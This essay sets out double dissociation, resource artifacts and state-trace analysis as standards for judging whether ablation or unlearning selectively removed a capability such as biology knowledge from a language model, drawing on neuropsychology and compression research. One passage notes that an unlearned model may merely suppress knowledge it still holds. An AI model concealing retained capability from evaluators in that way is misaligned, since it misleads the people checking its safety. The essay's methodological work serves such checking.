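# Double dissociation as a standard of evidence that one capability was selectively removed from an AI model

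## What is a double dissociation, and why ask for one when a capability is removed?

A double dissociation is a pattern of evidence in which one lesion impairs task I but spares task II, and another lesion does the reverse. Neuropsychologists, who study how brain injuries affect thought and behaviour, have used it since the 1950s to argue that two abilities depend on different parts of the brain, or of the mind. AI researchers now damage language models on purpose, sometimes to learn what each part does and sometimes to remove an ability they think dangerous. Like neuropsychologists, they then have to infer from test scores which abilities the damage affected.

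In a hypothetical example, a language model (a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next) scores 72% on a biology exam and 70% on a history exam. After researchers alter the model, it scores 31% on biology and 69% on history. Each question has four options, so 31% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Claims that someone has removed a model's knowledge of biology usually rest on a result like this.

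The researchers have shown only that their alteration lowered one score and barely changed another. That is a much weaker claim than that the model no longer knows biology and has lost nothing else.

### What the two scores leave open

Researchers alter models in two main ways, ablation and unlearning. Ablation means disabling chosen parts of a model to see what changes. These parts may be neurons, attention heads (components that carry information from one word to another), directions in the model's internal activity, or weights (the numbers that training adjusts). *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) compares silencing weights and activity to lesioning a brain, and notes that neuropsychologists and researchers who study the internals of language models have so far worked largely independently. Unlearning means changing a trained model, typically through further training,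 so that it loses specified knowledge or abilities. An unlearning method uses a forget set, the data whose effect on the model it should erase, and a retain set, the data whose effect it should keep. For the biology case, the forget set might hold virology papers and the retain set ordinary encyclopaedia articles.

Whichever method they use, the researchers have a target capability, which they mean to remove, and at least one control capability, which they test to check that it survives. In this example, the target is biology and the control is history. Selectivity is the degree to which the intervention harms the target and leaves the controls intact.

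A capability is what a model can do across all the ways someone might call on it, and a test score records how it did in only one of them. In *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, the American psychologist Karl Lashley (1930) described training rats to choose between a brighter and a darker option in a test box, then destroying the visual area at the back of the brain. The rats lost the habit completely, but other methods showed that they could still see differences in brightness. They had lost the link between seeing the difference and acting on it in that box, and they could relearn it with practice. A researcher who had only the box scores would have wrongly concluded that the rats could not see differences in brightness.

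The fall from 72 to 31 has several possible explanations besides a clean removal. The biology exam may be harder than the history exam, so that a modest loss of general ability lowers only the biology score. The intervention may have damaged the model broadly, with a history exam too coarse to detect it. The model may still have the knowledge but no longer reveal it. Or it may also have lost chemistry and medicine, which nobody tested.

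General damage is a real concern in published work. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) measured how well a model's internal activity predicts recordings from human brains, before and after ablation. Disabling what the researchers call the core made these predictions worse, but it also made the model drastically worse at predicting ordinary text. The researchers concede that their results may partly reflect general damage to the model. Ablating random parts for comparison made this less likely but did not rule it out.

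### Lashley's rats and Teuber's objection

The harder-test explanation also starts with Lashley. *A little history goes a long way* recounts that for much of the first half of the twentieth century, the prevailing view was that memory is spread widely over the brain. This was partly because of Lashley's experiments. According to W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate*, he trained large numbers of white rats on mazes, measured their learning by counting false turns, and then cut out brain tissue in systematically varied ways.

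For the maze, destroying equal amounts of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, produced equal loss regardless of location. But only injury to one visual region, the area striata, abolished the brightness habit.

Destroying the area striata also wrecked the maze habit, just as destroying any other region of the same size did. Lashley found that the maze didn't require sight. Rats he blinded after training still ran it correctly, and destroying the area striata abolished the habit even in rats that had been blind when they learned it. A region can be indispensable for one function and also contribute to another that has no obvious connection to the first.

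Lashley's comparison of easy and hard mazes is even more relevant to the biology case. Rats lost the habit of a complex maze once a lesion took more than 15% of the cortex, wherever it fell, but kept the habit of a simpler maze after lesions of up to 50%. A researcher who removed 30% of the cortex and tested both mazes would find the complex-maze habit gone and the simple one intact. That result could easily be mistaken for the discovery of a complex-maze centre, which does not exist. Lashley cites similar results from monkeys. After losing their frontal or parietal lobes, they could still open simple puzzle boxes but not a box that combined the same latches.

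In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber turned this into a general objection, which the philosopher Martin Davies's *Double Dissociation* (2010) reconstructs. Damage to the temporal lobes on both sides of the brain makes it hard to tell things apart by sight. If patients with such damage can still tell things apart by touch, that is a single dissociation, in which one lesion impairs one task and spares another. Teuber argued that this result might show only that vision is more vulnerable than touch to temporal lesions, not that the temporal lobes serve vision in particular. Both could depend on the same tissue, with vision needing more of it. He called this "hierarchy of function rather than separate localization". Neuropsychologists now call a loss of this kind a resource artifact.

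His remedy was to look for a lesion somewhere else that does the opposite. Patient A, with temporal damage, fails at visual discrimination and manages touch. Patient B, with damage at a different site, fails at touch and manages vision. Each piece of this does separate work:

- A's failure at vision is evidence that vision depends on an area that includes the site of A's lesion.
- B's success at vision is evidence that this area does not extend as far as the site of B's lesion.
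- B's failure at touch is evidence that touch is not just the tougher of the two tasks, since here is a brain that lost touch and kept vision.

Later researchers were more interested in the parts of the mind than in places in the brain, so they dropped the condition about different sites and kept the rest.

Davies separates the question of localization from the question of dedication. A function is localized to a region if it depends on that region and not on others, which researchers can check by lesioning different regions and giving the same test each time. A region is dedicated to a function if it serves no others, and checking this requires giving more tests after the same lesion. In Lashley's work, the brightness habit is localized to the area striata, but the area striata is not dedicated to it.

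People who want to remove a capability such as biology from a model need to know whether it depends on parts they did not touch, which would make the removal incomplete, and whether the parts they disabled also serve something else, which would make it unselective. Two tests can never fully establish that the disabled parts serve nothing else. Teuber's own example included evidence about vision and touch but none about telling sounds apart, so the temporal lobes might have been doing that as well.

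### HM and KF

The most famous double dissociation in psychology concerns memory, and two patients carry most of it.

HM was a young man whose epilepsy no medication controlled. In September 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed tissue from the inner side of both his temporal lobes, extending about eight centimetres from their tips. In *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions*, Scoville and Milner (1957) reported that his seizures eased for a time and his IQ was 112, slightly higher than before, but he could no longer form lasting memories of events. Half an hour after lunch he could not name anything he had eaten, or remember having eaten. On a standard test of learning word pairs, he scored zero on the hard pairs, did poorly on the easy ones and did not improve with practice.

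HM did much better over short intervals. Scoville and Milner noted that he and the other severely affected patients could remember a three-figure number for several minutes if nobody distracted them. Wickelgren (1968), in *Sparing of Short-Term Memory in an Amnesic Patient*, tested HM's recognition of numbers and musical pitches after short delays and concluded that his short-term memory appeared normal. In *Developing the Concept of Working Memory*, Alan Baddeley (2021) recalls doubting his colleague Elizabeth Warrington's claim that amnesic patients forget immediately once interrupted. When they tested one such patient together, she forgot at the normal rate over short intervals.

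KF had the opposite problem. A motorcycle accident had fractured his skull and injured the left side of his brain. Warrington and Shallice (1969), in *The Selective Impairment of Auditory Verbal Short-Term Memory*, found that he could repeat at most two spoken digits, and on some trials only one or none. Yet he could still learn new material. His score of 14.5 on the word-pair test was well within the normal range, against an average of 15.72 for his age group. He learned a list of ten spoken words in seven trials, where healthy people took nine on average, and he still recalled seven of them two months later.

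| | Repeating digits (short-term) | Learning word pairs (long-term) |
|---|---|---|
| HM | Six forward, five backward | Zero on hard pairs, low on easy pairs |
| KF | Two at best | 14.5, against a norm of 15.72 |

At the time, most psychologists held a hierarchical model of memory, in which information reaches the long-term store only by passing through the short-term store. On that model, long-term memory needs everything short-term memory needs, plus something more. HM's case fits the model because he kept the short-term store and lost only the additional part. But the model also implies that someone who loses short-term memory can't form new long-term memories, because new information would have no way in. KF had lost short-term memory and could still form long-term memories. Davies relates that when Warrington first described the pattern to Tim Shallice, he told her it was "theoretically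 impossible". The case pushed psychologists towards models in which information can reach long-term memory without passing through the store people use to repeat digits.

KF's results in the table contradicted the hierarchy. Alone, they would not have established two separate systems, because repeating digits might just be the more easily impaired of the two tasks. HM's results rule out that explanation, since he could repeat digits but could not learn word pairs.

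Much of the strength of the KF report comes from experiments unrelated to long-term memory, which checked whether his score measured the capability being tested. To find out whether he misheard the digits, Warrington and Shallice read him lists at the usual speed and asked him to tap whenever a particular number or letter came up. He missed one in forty. To find out whether he had trouble speaking, they let him point to the digits on a card, and he did no better than when he said them aloud. Someone testing a model can run similar checks by changing how the questions are presented and what form the answers take.

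Neither patient fits the table exactly. KF also spelled at the level of a six-year-old and spoke haltingly. He did distinctly better with digits he saw than with digits he heard, so "short-term memory" is too broad a name for what he had lost. "Long-term memory" is also too broad for HM's loss, because Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968) found in *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome* that he could still learn new motor skills and showed some perceptual learning.

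Other research also casts doubt on whether HM's short-term memory was intact. *Short-term retention of relational memory in amnesia revisited* tested five amnesic patients and concluded that accurate memory for relations between items depends on the hippocampus, a structure inside the temporal lobe, even over short delays. A review, *A cognitive nose?*, reports some short-term impairment after temporal-lobe damage like HM's, though milder than the long-term loss. These findings fit the neurologist Kurt Goldstein's view, described in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* (Ramminger, Peper and Wendt, 2023), that a brain lesion seldom affects only one function and seldom abolishes that function entirely. The contrast between HM and KF still holds, but as a difference of degree between two broad groups of tasks.

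### The same table for a model

The biology case has only one damaged row. A double dissociation needs a further intervention, B, which researchers aim at history and apply to a fresh copy of the original model. With invented numbers again:

| | Biology exam | History exam |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 72 | 70 |
| After intervention A | 31 | 69 |
| After intervention B | 71 | 33 |

The biology column answers the localization question by showing which interventions lower the biology score and which don't. The dedication question is whether intervention A also lowers other scores, and the rest of its row shows which ones.

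Row B deals with the worry that biology is simply the more fragile subject, because here is a damaged model that lost history and kept biology. It also helps against general damage, provided B disturbed the model about as much as A did. If B was a far gentler intervention, the high biology score after it proves little. For chemistry and medicine the table is no help at all, since it has no column for them. (A team that only wants biology gone may fairly ask why it should learn to remove history, but that is a matter of how to design the test.)

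In some respects a model is a much better subject than a patient. Ramminger and colleagues repeat a long-standing criticism of double dissociations in neuropsychology, that the evidence is gathered after the fact and not from experiments. For example, no researcher chose the location of KF's skull fracture or tested his digit span beforehand. Researchers who work on a model choose the lesion, know every score beforehand, and can give different lesions to any number of identical copies.

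The comparison is still difficult with that control. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) disabled one attention head or layer component at a time and tested whether the damage fell differently on a model's comprehension and its production of language. To avoid confusing a more severe injury with a more selective one, the study measured how far each ablation shifted the model's next-word predictions. Even so, the researchers withdrew two of their summary statistics. One depended on an arbitrary choice of scale. The other was explained by a term that appears in both scores, which makes them move together whatever the model is doing.

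A result can also depend on the data used to choose the lesion. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) used a classifier, a program trained to tell kinds of language apart, to pick which parts of a model to disable, and reports isolating distinct circuits for functions such as grammatical fluency. But the effects of those lesions depended on the classifier's training data, so the result is weaker evidence about the model's grammar in general than about how it handles grammar in similar text.

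### An argument to the best explanation

Teuber described the double dissociation as the evidence needed for "conclusive proof". That was too strong. Lawrence Weiskrantz, a fellow psychologist, objected in 1968 that the pattern doesn't logically guarantee the conclusion. He later called the inference "a pragmatic argument, but no less valuable for that".

Davies's paper defends this more modest reading. He thinks it is unhelpful received wisdom that neuropsychologists use a special rule to infer separate parts from a double dissociation. There is no such rule, and no reason to expect one, because a theory that explains some evidence has to go beyond it, so the evidence cannot entail the theory in any field. Researchers list explanations that could account for the pattern, then ask which is most probable given everything else they know and which would explain the most if true. The two-route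 model of memory beat the hierarchical model because it could explain KF's case and the hierarchical model could not, but that does not rule out other models that might be proposed later.

This can be put in terms of probability. Let T1 be the theory that one system performs both tasks, T2 the theory that separate systems perform them, and DD the observation of a double dissociation. Bayes' theorem gives

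P(T2 | DD) / P(T1 | DD) = [P(DD | T2) / P(DD | T1)] × [P(T2) / P(T1)].

The last ratio compares the probabilities of the theories before the observation. The middle ratio, called the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely a double dissociation is if T2 is true than if T1 is, and it determines how far the observation shifts that comparison.

Davies gives an example with made-up probabilities and a simplified brain that has two locations. If one system does both tasks, two patients will show a double dissociation by accident one time in a thousand, wherever their lesions are. If there are two systems, both may spread over the whole brain, and the chance is still one in a thousand. Or each may have its own location, in which case lesions in different places produce the pattern one time in ten and lesions in the same place never do. If all these possibilities are equally likely, the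 chance of the pattern given two systems is 0.0255, so seeing it favours two systems over one by a factor of 25.5. If we also learn that the lesions were in different places, the factor rises to 50.5.

So Teuber's condition about different sites does add support, but only if we assume that the two patients' brains have the same layout. If the systems could just as easily have swapped places between one patient and the other, the extra support disappears.

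Ablation does well by this standard because the researchers know where both lesions are, and two copies of one model have the same layout. Unlearning does less well because further training can shift weights throughout a model, so it may be unclear whether two interventions changed different places or the same ones. With either method, a factor of 25 or 50 is not conclusive. If there was already strong evidence for a single system, a double dissociation can make two systems much more likely than before and still leave a single system more likely overall.

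The likelihood ratio also depends on which explanations are being compared. Suppose the alternative to removal is suppression, meaning that intervention A taught the model to answer biology questions at random, intervention B did the same for history, and the model still has all the knowledge. Suppression would produce the table of model scores as reliably as two real removals would. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations is therefore about one, and more exams in the same format won't change it.

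## Can damage to one shared resource look like selective loss?

Yes, and damage to a single resource can even look like a double dissociation. Teuber thought that finding the opposite pattern in a second patient solved this problem. Tim Shallice, who had tested KF with Warrington, showed in his 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* that only a stricter version of the double dissociation does.

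Davies quotes Shallice's simplest example, a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Reading rare words is more demanding, so nobody would infer that the brain has separate systems for common and rare words. Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes*, draw an analogy with an injured leg, which may still be good enough for walking but not for running.

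### One resource, two curves

Shallice assumes that each part of a system has some amount of a resource, that damage to the part reduces that amount, and that a task score never goes up when the amount goes down. The argument works for any such resource, which in a model might be the number of working neurons or the precision of the weights.

A performance/resource curve plots a task's score against the amount of a resource that remains. The curve can be straight, or flat and then steep, but it can never fall as the resource grows. Two tasks that use the same resource can have different curves. Lashley's mazes would be an example, with scores on the complex maze dropping much sooner than scores on the simple maze as the resource shrinks.

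Two tasks that share a resource can show more than a single dissociation if their scores follow different curves as the resource is damaged. In the following invented example, both tasks depend only on one resource. The score on task II is 100 times the resource left. The score on task I holds up under mild damage, then drops sharply as the damage increases.

| Resource left | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
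| 1.0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 90 |
| 0.7 | 95 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 69 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 10 |

For example, a mildly damaged system with 0.7 of the resource left does 25 points better on task I than on task II. A severely damaged system with 0.3 left does 10 points better on task II than on task I. A researcher who looked at each system separately would say that the first had mainly lost task II and the second had mainly lost task I, which sounds like a double dissociation.

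But the severely damaged system is worse on both tasks, scoring 20 against 95 and 30 against 70. Having more of the same damage fully explains the difference. The curves cross somewhere between 0.5 and 0.3, so any two systems from opposite sides of that crossing will differ in which task they do better on. The two systems could be copies of one language model that received a low and a high dose (strength) of the same intervention, such as disabling a small and a large share of its neurons.

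### Each system has to beat the other

Shallice distinguishes two patterns that people tend to run together:

- **Within-system differences:** one system does significantly better on task I than on task II, and another does significantly better on task II than on task I.
- **Between-system differences:** one system does significantly better than the other on task I, and the other does significantly better on task II.

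The worked example has the within-system differences but lacks the between-system ones. A double dissociation with both is a crossover.

Damage to a single shared resource cannot produce a crossover, in which each of two damaged systems beats the other on one task. One of the systems must have at least as much of the resource left as the other. Scores never go up when the resource goes down, so that system does at least as well on both tasks, and the other can't beat it on either. This holds whatever the exact shapes of the two curves that relate the resource to the task scores.

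HM and KF meet this standard because HM could repeat far more digits than KF, while KF was far better at learning word pairs. The two invented interventions also meet it, since each altered model scores higher than the other on one of the two exams, biology or history. Intervention A alone doesn't, because there is no second altered model to compare with the first.

Teuber's own definition instead required each patient's better score to be normal. Neuropsychologists call this kind of dissociation classical, and Shallice (1991), in *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure*, recommends "strong" and "classical" dissociations to minimise artifacts such as differences in resource demand. But Davies points out that even when both dissociations are classical, one of the between-system differences can be too small to be significant.

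Comparing each system with a norm instead of with the other system can make damage to one shared resource look like a double dissociation. Suppose that 85 or more counts as normal on either task. System C scores 95 on task I and 84 on task II, and system D scores 60 on task I and 86 on task II. By that cutoff, C has lost only task II and D has lost only task I. The only evidence that D is better than C at either task is a two-point difference on task II. If the true score of both systems on that task is about 85, one resource explains all four scores. D has less of it than C, which greatly lowers its score on task I but barely changes its score on task II.

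A crossover also doesn't need any score to be normal. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* (Schmidt and Biafora, 2023) makes a related point about research on perception without awareness. To show a simple dissociation, researchers must establish that viewers have no awareness of a stimulus, which critics have disputed for decades. A double dissociation only requires that one measure goes up while the other goes down. In one experiment the paper cites, a briefly shown image increasingly affected how fast viewers responded, while they became worse at identifying it. Two measures that behave like this can't both depend monotonically (always in the same direction) on a single source of information.

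In the biology example, too, it is very hard to show that an intervention had no effect on the history score, but much easier to show that the model is better at history and worse at biology than another damaged model.

### Two resources that both tasks use

A crossover result rules out damage to one shared resource as the explanation, but not damage to two. Davies describes a system with two modules, M1 and M2, where both tasks depend on both modules but to different degrees. Suppose the score on task I is 80 times the fraction of M1 left plus 20 times the fraction of M2 left, and the score on task II is calculated with the weights swapped.

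| | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 100 | 100 |
| A quarter of M1 left | 40 | 85 |
| A quarter of M2 left | 85 | 40 |

Each damaged system scores 45 points higher than the other on one of the two tasks. With the cutoff at 85, the double dissociation is even classical. Yet no part of this system serves only one task. Davies calls the two halves of the pattern complementary resource artifacts.

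In this case, task I can't be fully removed without also destroying task II. Destroying M1 completely lowers the task I score to 20 and takes 20 points off task II. The rest of task I depends on M2, and destroying M2 as well would eliminate what is left of task II. A researcher who looked only at the table would see a convincing crossover and could miss this problem.

Real systems may or may not be built like this, but the example shows what a crossover establishes, which is that the two interventions did not simply do different amounts of the same damage.

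### When damage can raise a score

Shallice's proof depends on the condition that losing some of the resource never improves a score. Suppose an intervention only makes a model more likely to refuse requests, and researchers measure how often it refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones. A higher dose raises the first score and lowers the second. Two copies of the model given different doses will therefore each beat the other on one measure, so a single process can produce a crossover.

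Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argued that a single process can produce what look like single and double dissociations. To avoid this problem, they suggested looking for a reversed association, in which performance on two tasks rises and falls together across some conditions and moves in opposite directions across others. Three conditions can be enough, since the same condition can appear in both comparisons.

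The proof is short. Let *p* be the level of a single process, and let the two scores be

t₁ = g₁(p) and t₂ = g₂(p).

Assume that g₁ and g₂ are both strictly monotonic, so each score either always rises with *p* or always falls with it. The two may go in different directions. Because g₁ never turns back, each value of t₁ corresponds to only one value of *p*, and we can work backwards from the score to the process:

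p = g₁⁻¹(t₁), and therefore t₂ = g₂(g₁⁻¹(t₁)).

A monotonic function of a monotonic function is itself monotonic, so t₂ must either always rise with t₁ or always fall with it. If t₂ rises with t₁ in some conditions and falls with it in others, there is more than one process.

In the refusal example, the two scores always move in opposite directions, which fits a single process. If we add a copy so badly damaged that it can only produce gibberish, which counts as neither a refusal nor an answer, both scores fall together and the association reverses. A reversed association shows that a second process exists, but not what it is. Here the two processes are the readiness to refuse and the ability to write sensible text, rather than one system for refusing harmful requests and another for answering harmless ones.

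Dunn and Kirsner also held that the pattern appears only if the processes are functionally independent, meaning that the level of one does not fix the level of the other. Kadlec and van Rooij (2003), in *Beyond Existence*, found a counterexample. Let the score on task I be the sum of two processes, p₁ + p₂, and let the second process depend entirely on the first, with p₂ = −p₁². Then

t₁ = p₁ − p₁²,

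which rises until p₁ reaches 0.5 and then falls. Both processes help the task, one setting controls them both, and every function in the example is monotonic, but the score still goes up and comes down again. (The paper asks for both processes to be non-negative, which −p₁² isn't. Using p₂ = 1 − p₁² for p₁ between 0 and 1 repairs this and leaves the argument unchanged.)

The repaired version shows the reversed association once we add a task II that scores 3p₁ + p₂. As p₁ increases from 0.2 to 0.4, task I rises from 1.16 to 1.24 and task II from 1.56 to 2.04. As p₁ increases further to 0.8, task I falls back to 1.16 while task II rises to 2.76. There are two processes, as Dunn and Kirsner's proof requires, but they are not independent.

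An unlearning method might do something similar if it made a model more cautious and weakened its recall at the same rate. The scores could show a reversed association even though no dose of the method would change caution without also changing recall.

Kadlec and van Rooij also identify when crossover is enough without the reversal. If both scores always rise with the processes they depend on, a single case of the scores moving in opposite directions refutes both a one-process model and a model in which two processes rise and fall together. This assumption about the scores is the same as Shallice's condition on performance/resource curves.

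That assumption is usually reasonable for brain injuries but less safe for models. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) cites Duan's finding that storing the weights of the model Gemma-2-2B at lower precision (seven-bit quantization) degraded 18.7% of its active features, which are recurring patterns in its internal activity, but improved its predictions of text. If any score rises above the original model's, researchers should look for a reversed association before they conclude much from a crossover.

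### Plotting the target against the control

All of these tests are easier to apply on a single graph. State-trace analysis, which the psychologist Donald Bamber introduced in 1979, plots scores on one task against scores on another, with one point for each condition. For altered models, the horizontal axis can show the control score and the vertical axis the target score, with one point for each dose of each intervention. Because the graph has no axis for dose, it can include both a model with 5% of its neurons disabled and a model after 200 steps of unlearning without a common unit of damage.

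If one shared resource explains all the results, and damage never raises a score, the points fall on one rising curve, apart from noise. In a crossover, one point lies below and to the right of another because its model is better at the control and worse at the target.

Suppose that, as well as applying intervention A, the researchers in the biology example disable growing numbers of neurons at random.

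| Alteration | History (control) | Biology (target) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 72 |
| Random 5% of neurons disabled | 69 | 64 |
| Random 10% | 66 | 52 |
| Random 20% | 58 | 38 |
| Random 30% | 43 | 29 |
| Intervention A | 69 | 31 |

The random damage traces a rising curve on which biology falls faster than history, so biology is the more fragile exam. Intervention A lies off the curve. Compared with the model that lost a random 20% of its neurons, it is 11 points better at history and 7 points worse at biology. No single resource could produce both differences. (If each exam has 400 questions, every score has a standard error of about two and a half points, so the difference in biology only just counts.)

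The researchers got this crossover without learning how to remove history. The comparison model had also lost a great deal of biology, but it only had to keep more biology and less history than the model given intervention A. Such a crossover is much easier to produce than a full double dissociation with an opposite lesion, and it answers the same objection about a shared resource. However, it gives no evidence that any lesion can remove history and leave biology intact.

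If disabling a random 10% of neurons had instead left history at 69 and biology at 33, intervention A's scores of 69 and 31 would have fallen almost exactly on the curve. The scores would look just as impressive in isolation, but random damage could have produced nearly the same result.

Ashby and Bamber (2022) prove a general version of this in *State trace analysis*. They consider models with one varying parameter, where neither task's score ever falls as the parameter grows. A set of results fits such a model if and only if no two conditions show one task's score rising while the other's falls. They call the pattern of one score rising while the other falls a double dissociation, though by the definitions used here it is a between-system crossover. They also conclude that points on one rising curve may or may not include a single dissociation, so finding such a curve is not evidence for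 or against one.

A single dissociation is weak evidence in this kind of argument because an apparently unchanged score could hide a small loss or a small gain, and the difference is too small to measure. The original model scored 70 on history, and it scored 69 after intervention A, which lowered its biology score. If the true change in history was a loss of one point, damage to one shared resource can explain both declines. Such damage can't explain a true gain of one point in history while biology fell.

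### The number of systems

Some psychologists have tried to use these plots to count the systems in the mind. Stephens and colleagues re-examined 28 studies that compared how people learn categories that follow a simple rule with how they learn categories that require combining two features. Each study had reported some dissociation between the two. In almost all the plots, the points fell on a single rising curve, and Stephens and colleagues concluded that many of the dissociations thought to reflect distinct processes disappear under the stricter test.

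Ashby and Bamber reject this conclusion. The studies had predicted single dissociations, which a rising curve doesn't rule out. A single parameter can also produce a plot that departs from a rising curve. If learners divide their attention between two features, giving more of it to one feature steadily improves their sorting by that feature alone. But it improves their sorting by both features only until the split is even, and then makes it worse. Varying the split therefore produces a curve that rises and then falls. So a reversed association points to a second process only if each score depends monotonically on the process behind it.

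Their main objection is that the number of parameters is not the number of systems. In their example, someone fires a cannon, varying the barrel's angle and the weights of the powder and ball, and records how high the ball goes, how long it stays up and how far it travels. Two numbers, the ball's vertical and horizontal speeds, determine all three results. People who accept the same equations may still disagree about whether this is one process or two. One may say there is only Newtonian motion. Another may say that the powder and ball set the speed while the barrel sets the direction. A third may separate the vertical motion, which gravity affects, from the horizontal motion, which it doesn't.

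The cannon also illustrates how the plot works. The maximum height is v²/2g and the time in the air is 2v/g, where v is the vertical speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity, so the height equals g/8 times the square of the time. A plot of height against time will stay on that one rising curve however the gunner changes the angle, powder or ball. Distance also depends on the horizontal speed, so a plot of distance against time can fill a region. The plots correctly separate measures that depend on one varying quantity from measures that depend on two, but they don't settle the three people's disagreement.

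Ashby and Bamber also prove that any plot without horizontal or vertical stretches that can come from a one-system model can also come from a multiple-system model, and vice versa. The proof uses their own definition of a system, which others might want to change. Ashby had already argued in *Is state-trace analysis an appropriate tool* (2014) that the method was never developed to count systems. In *State-trace analysis — Misrepresented and misunderstood* (2020), Stephens and colleagues, who defend the method, deny ever claiming that it is "the final arbiter" between theories. They argue that it improves on older ways of reasoning from the order of scores.

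Yeates, Wills and colleagues (2014), in *State-Trace Analysis*, tested the method on artificial neural networks, whose inner workings they knew. They trained small networks to predict sequences of left and right flashes. In one task, the third flash in each group of three was on the same side as the first, and in the other it was on the opposite side. The design was identical except for the learning rate, which sets how much a network changes after each error and was 0.15 for some networks and 0.4 for others. When Yeates and colleagues plotted learning on one task against learning on the other during training, the two learning rates gave two separate curves. Taking the learning rate into account raised the variance explained from 94.6% to 98.1%.

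The researchers were surprised, since most psychologists would describe such a network as a single system. But two things varied in the experiment, the amount of training and the learning rate, and the plot correctly reflected this by having more than one curve. The result is misleading only if someone takes two curves to mean two systems.

People who want to remove biology from a model mostly don't need to know how many systems the model has. They need to know whether their intervention did something that general damage wouldn't, and a count of how many quantities vary is the right kind of evidence for that. Yeates and colleagues' result is still a reason for caution. Two unlearning runs that differ only in learning rate might give two curves, and the gap between them wouldn't show that the runs had affected different parts of the model.

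### Damage aimed at nothing

Efforts to make language models cheaper to run have produced a lot of evidence about how large resource artifacts are in real models. Engineers quantize models, or prune them by removing a share of the weights, without trying to remove any particular ability. If some abilities are lost first, this shows how much apparent selectivity untargeted damage can produce.

*The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023) applied two pruning methods to six models with up to 33 billion weights. Removing more than about 30% of the weights hurt the models' recall of facts, but in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, survived the removal of 60 to 70%. The models could also still answer questions at higher levels of pruning if the prompt contained the necessary evidence. A researcher who pruned half the weights and ran only these tests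 would have found factual recall damaged and in-context learning intact, and might have claimed that pruning had selectively removed factual knowledge.

Lashley's two mazes gave a similar pattern, but the pattern alone doesn't prove that the cause is the same. Facts might have their own store, which pruning happened to hit hard. The study's other result makes a difference in demand more plausible. It found the same contrast between larger and smaller models that nobody had pruned. A small model has no lesion, so its weakness at recalling facts can't come from where the damage fell. (A separate store that takes up a lot of space would still fit both results.)

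Newer studies also find uneven losses, though not always in the same abilities. *UniComp* (2026) compressed two models, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and found that scores stayed fairly stable on knowledge exams but fell substantially on mathematics and other reasoning tests, especially after pruning. This doesn't contradict the 2023 result, because the tasks were different. Choosing the right answer from a list is easier than producing a fact unaided, and solving a mathematics problem is a different task from picking up a pattern from examples.

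*UniComp* also gives a reason to be careful about calling compression uniform. Some of the loss in reasoning depended on calibration data, the sample of text that a pruning method uses to select which weights to remove, and better data recovered part of the loss. Pruning based on such data already favours some abilities over others, so random ablation is a cleaner baseline.

Across reports, models do seem to lose rare and demanding abilities first. *ACE-Compression* (2026) found that broad knowledge and the ability to follow single instructions outlasted role-specific knowledge, the ability to infer what someone is thinking, and a stable persona. It describes the result as "shallow retention", where average scores remain acceptable after the underlying abilities have weakened. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* lists earlier reports of disproportionate losses on rare examples, long texts and languages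 with little training data. Shallice's patient who could read only common words fits the same pattern.

The choice of control matters a lot. If the target is a set of specialised facts about viruses and the control is a broad multiple-choice exam, almost any damage will seem selective, because the target's properties make it more fragile than the control.

If abilities always failed in the same order, researchers could look up how much loss to expect, but two papers disagree about whether they do. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026) argues that they do, while *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) reports that capabilities change "unevenly and in no fixed order". In the second study, researchers measured three responses in each of twelve models, after pruning that left 70% of the weights and after quantization to four-bit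 numbers. The order differed between series of models, and at the same setting some changes were a hundred times larger than others. After the researchers subtracted one measurable term, however, losses from pruning grew as a power of the amount removed until the model reached a cliff, and the exponent carried over from one family of models to another. This is close to a measured performance/resource curve that has the same shape across models but varies in scale.

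A difference between models in which capability suffers more doesn't refute a shared resource, since each model may have its own pair of curves. Even within one model, the order may change between a low dose and a high one simply because the curves cross, as in the worked example. A crossover within one model would refute a shared resource, for example if pruning left the model better at mathematics and worse at code than quantization did.

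For now, a team that claims to have removed biology knowledge from its model can't use another model's baseline. General damage might lower biology scores well before history scores in one model, and lower both together in another. The team has to damage copies of its own model to varying degrees, give them the same biology and history exams, and check whether the edited model's scores fall off the curve formed by the copies' scores.

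## Does a double dissociation show that two capabilities use separate parts?

Suppose that the edited model's scores do fall off the curve, and that another intervention has the opposite effect, destroying knowledge of history and sparing knowledge of biology. This double dissociation would not show that the model has one part for biology and another for history. Psychologists have often inferred separate parts of the mind from double dissociations. In the 1990s some of them began to test this inference on systems whose structure they already knew, mostly small neural networks that they had trained themselves. Several networks showed a double dissociation between two tasks even though they had no separate parts for them.

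### Concrete and abstract words

Some people with brain injuries read concrete words much better than abstract ones, and a few do the opposite. John Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005) cites one patient who read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract words, and another who read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones. If the word lists were comparable, this is a crossover, which damage to a single shared resource can't explain.

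Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, produced a similar pattern in a network that had no separate parts for the two kinds of word, since every connection took part in reading both. The network learned to turn the letters of 40 words into patterns of active features that stood for their meanings. Feedforward connections produced a rough version of the meaning from the letters. Recurrent connections, which looped between the units for meaning and a group of "clean-up" units, then refined it step by step.

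Concrete words had more features, and these features tended to occur together, so the recurrent loop became especially good at settling on their meanings. Abstract words depended more on a good first version of the meaning from the feedforward connections. Davies reports that removing 20% of the feedforward connections severely impaired the reading of abstract words and left concrete words relatively intact, while removing 70% of the recurrent connections hurt concrete words more. Together, these results are an example of complementary resource artifacts in a working network.

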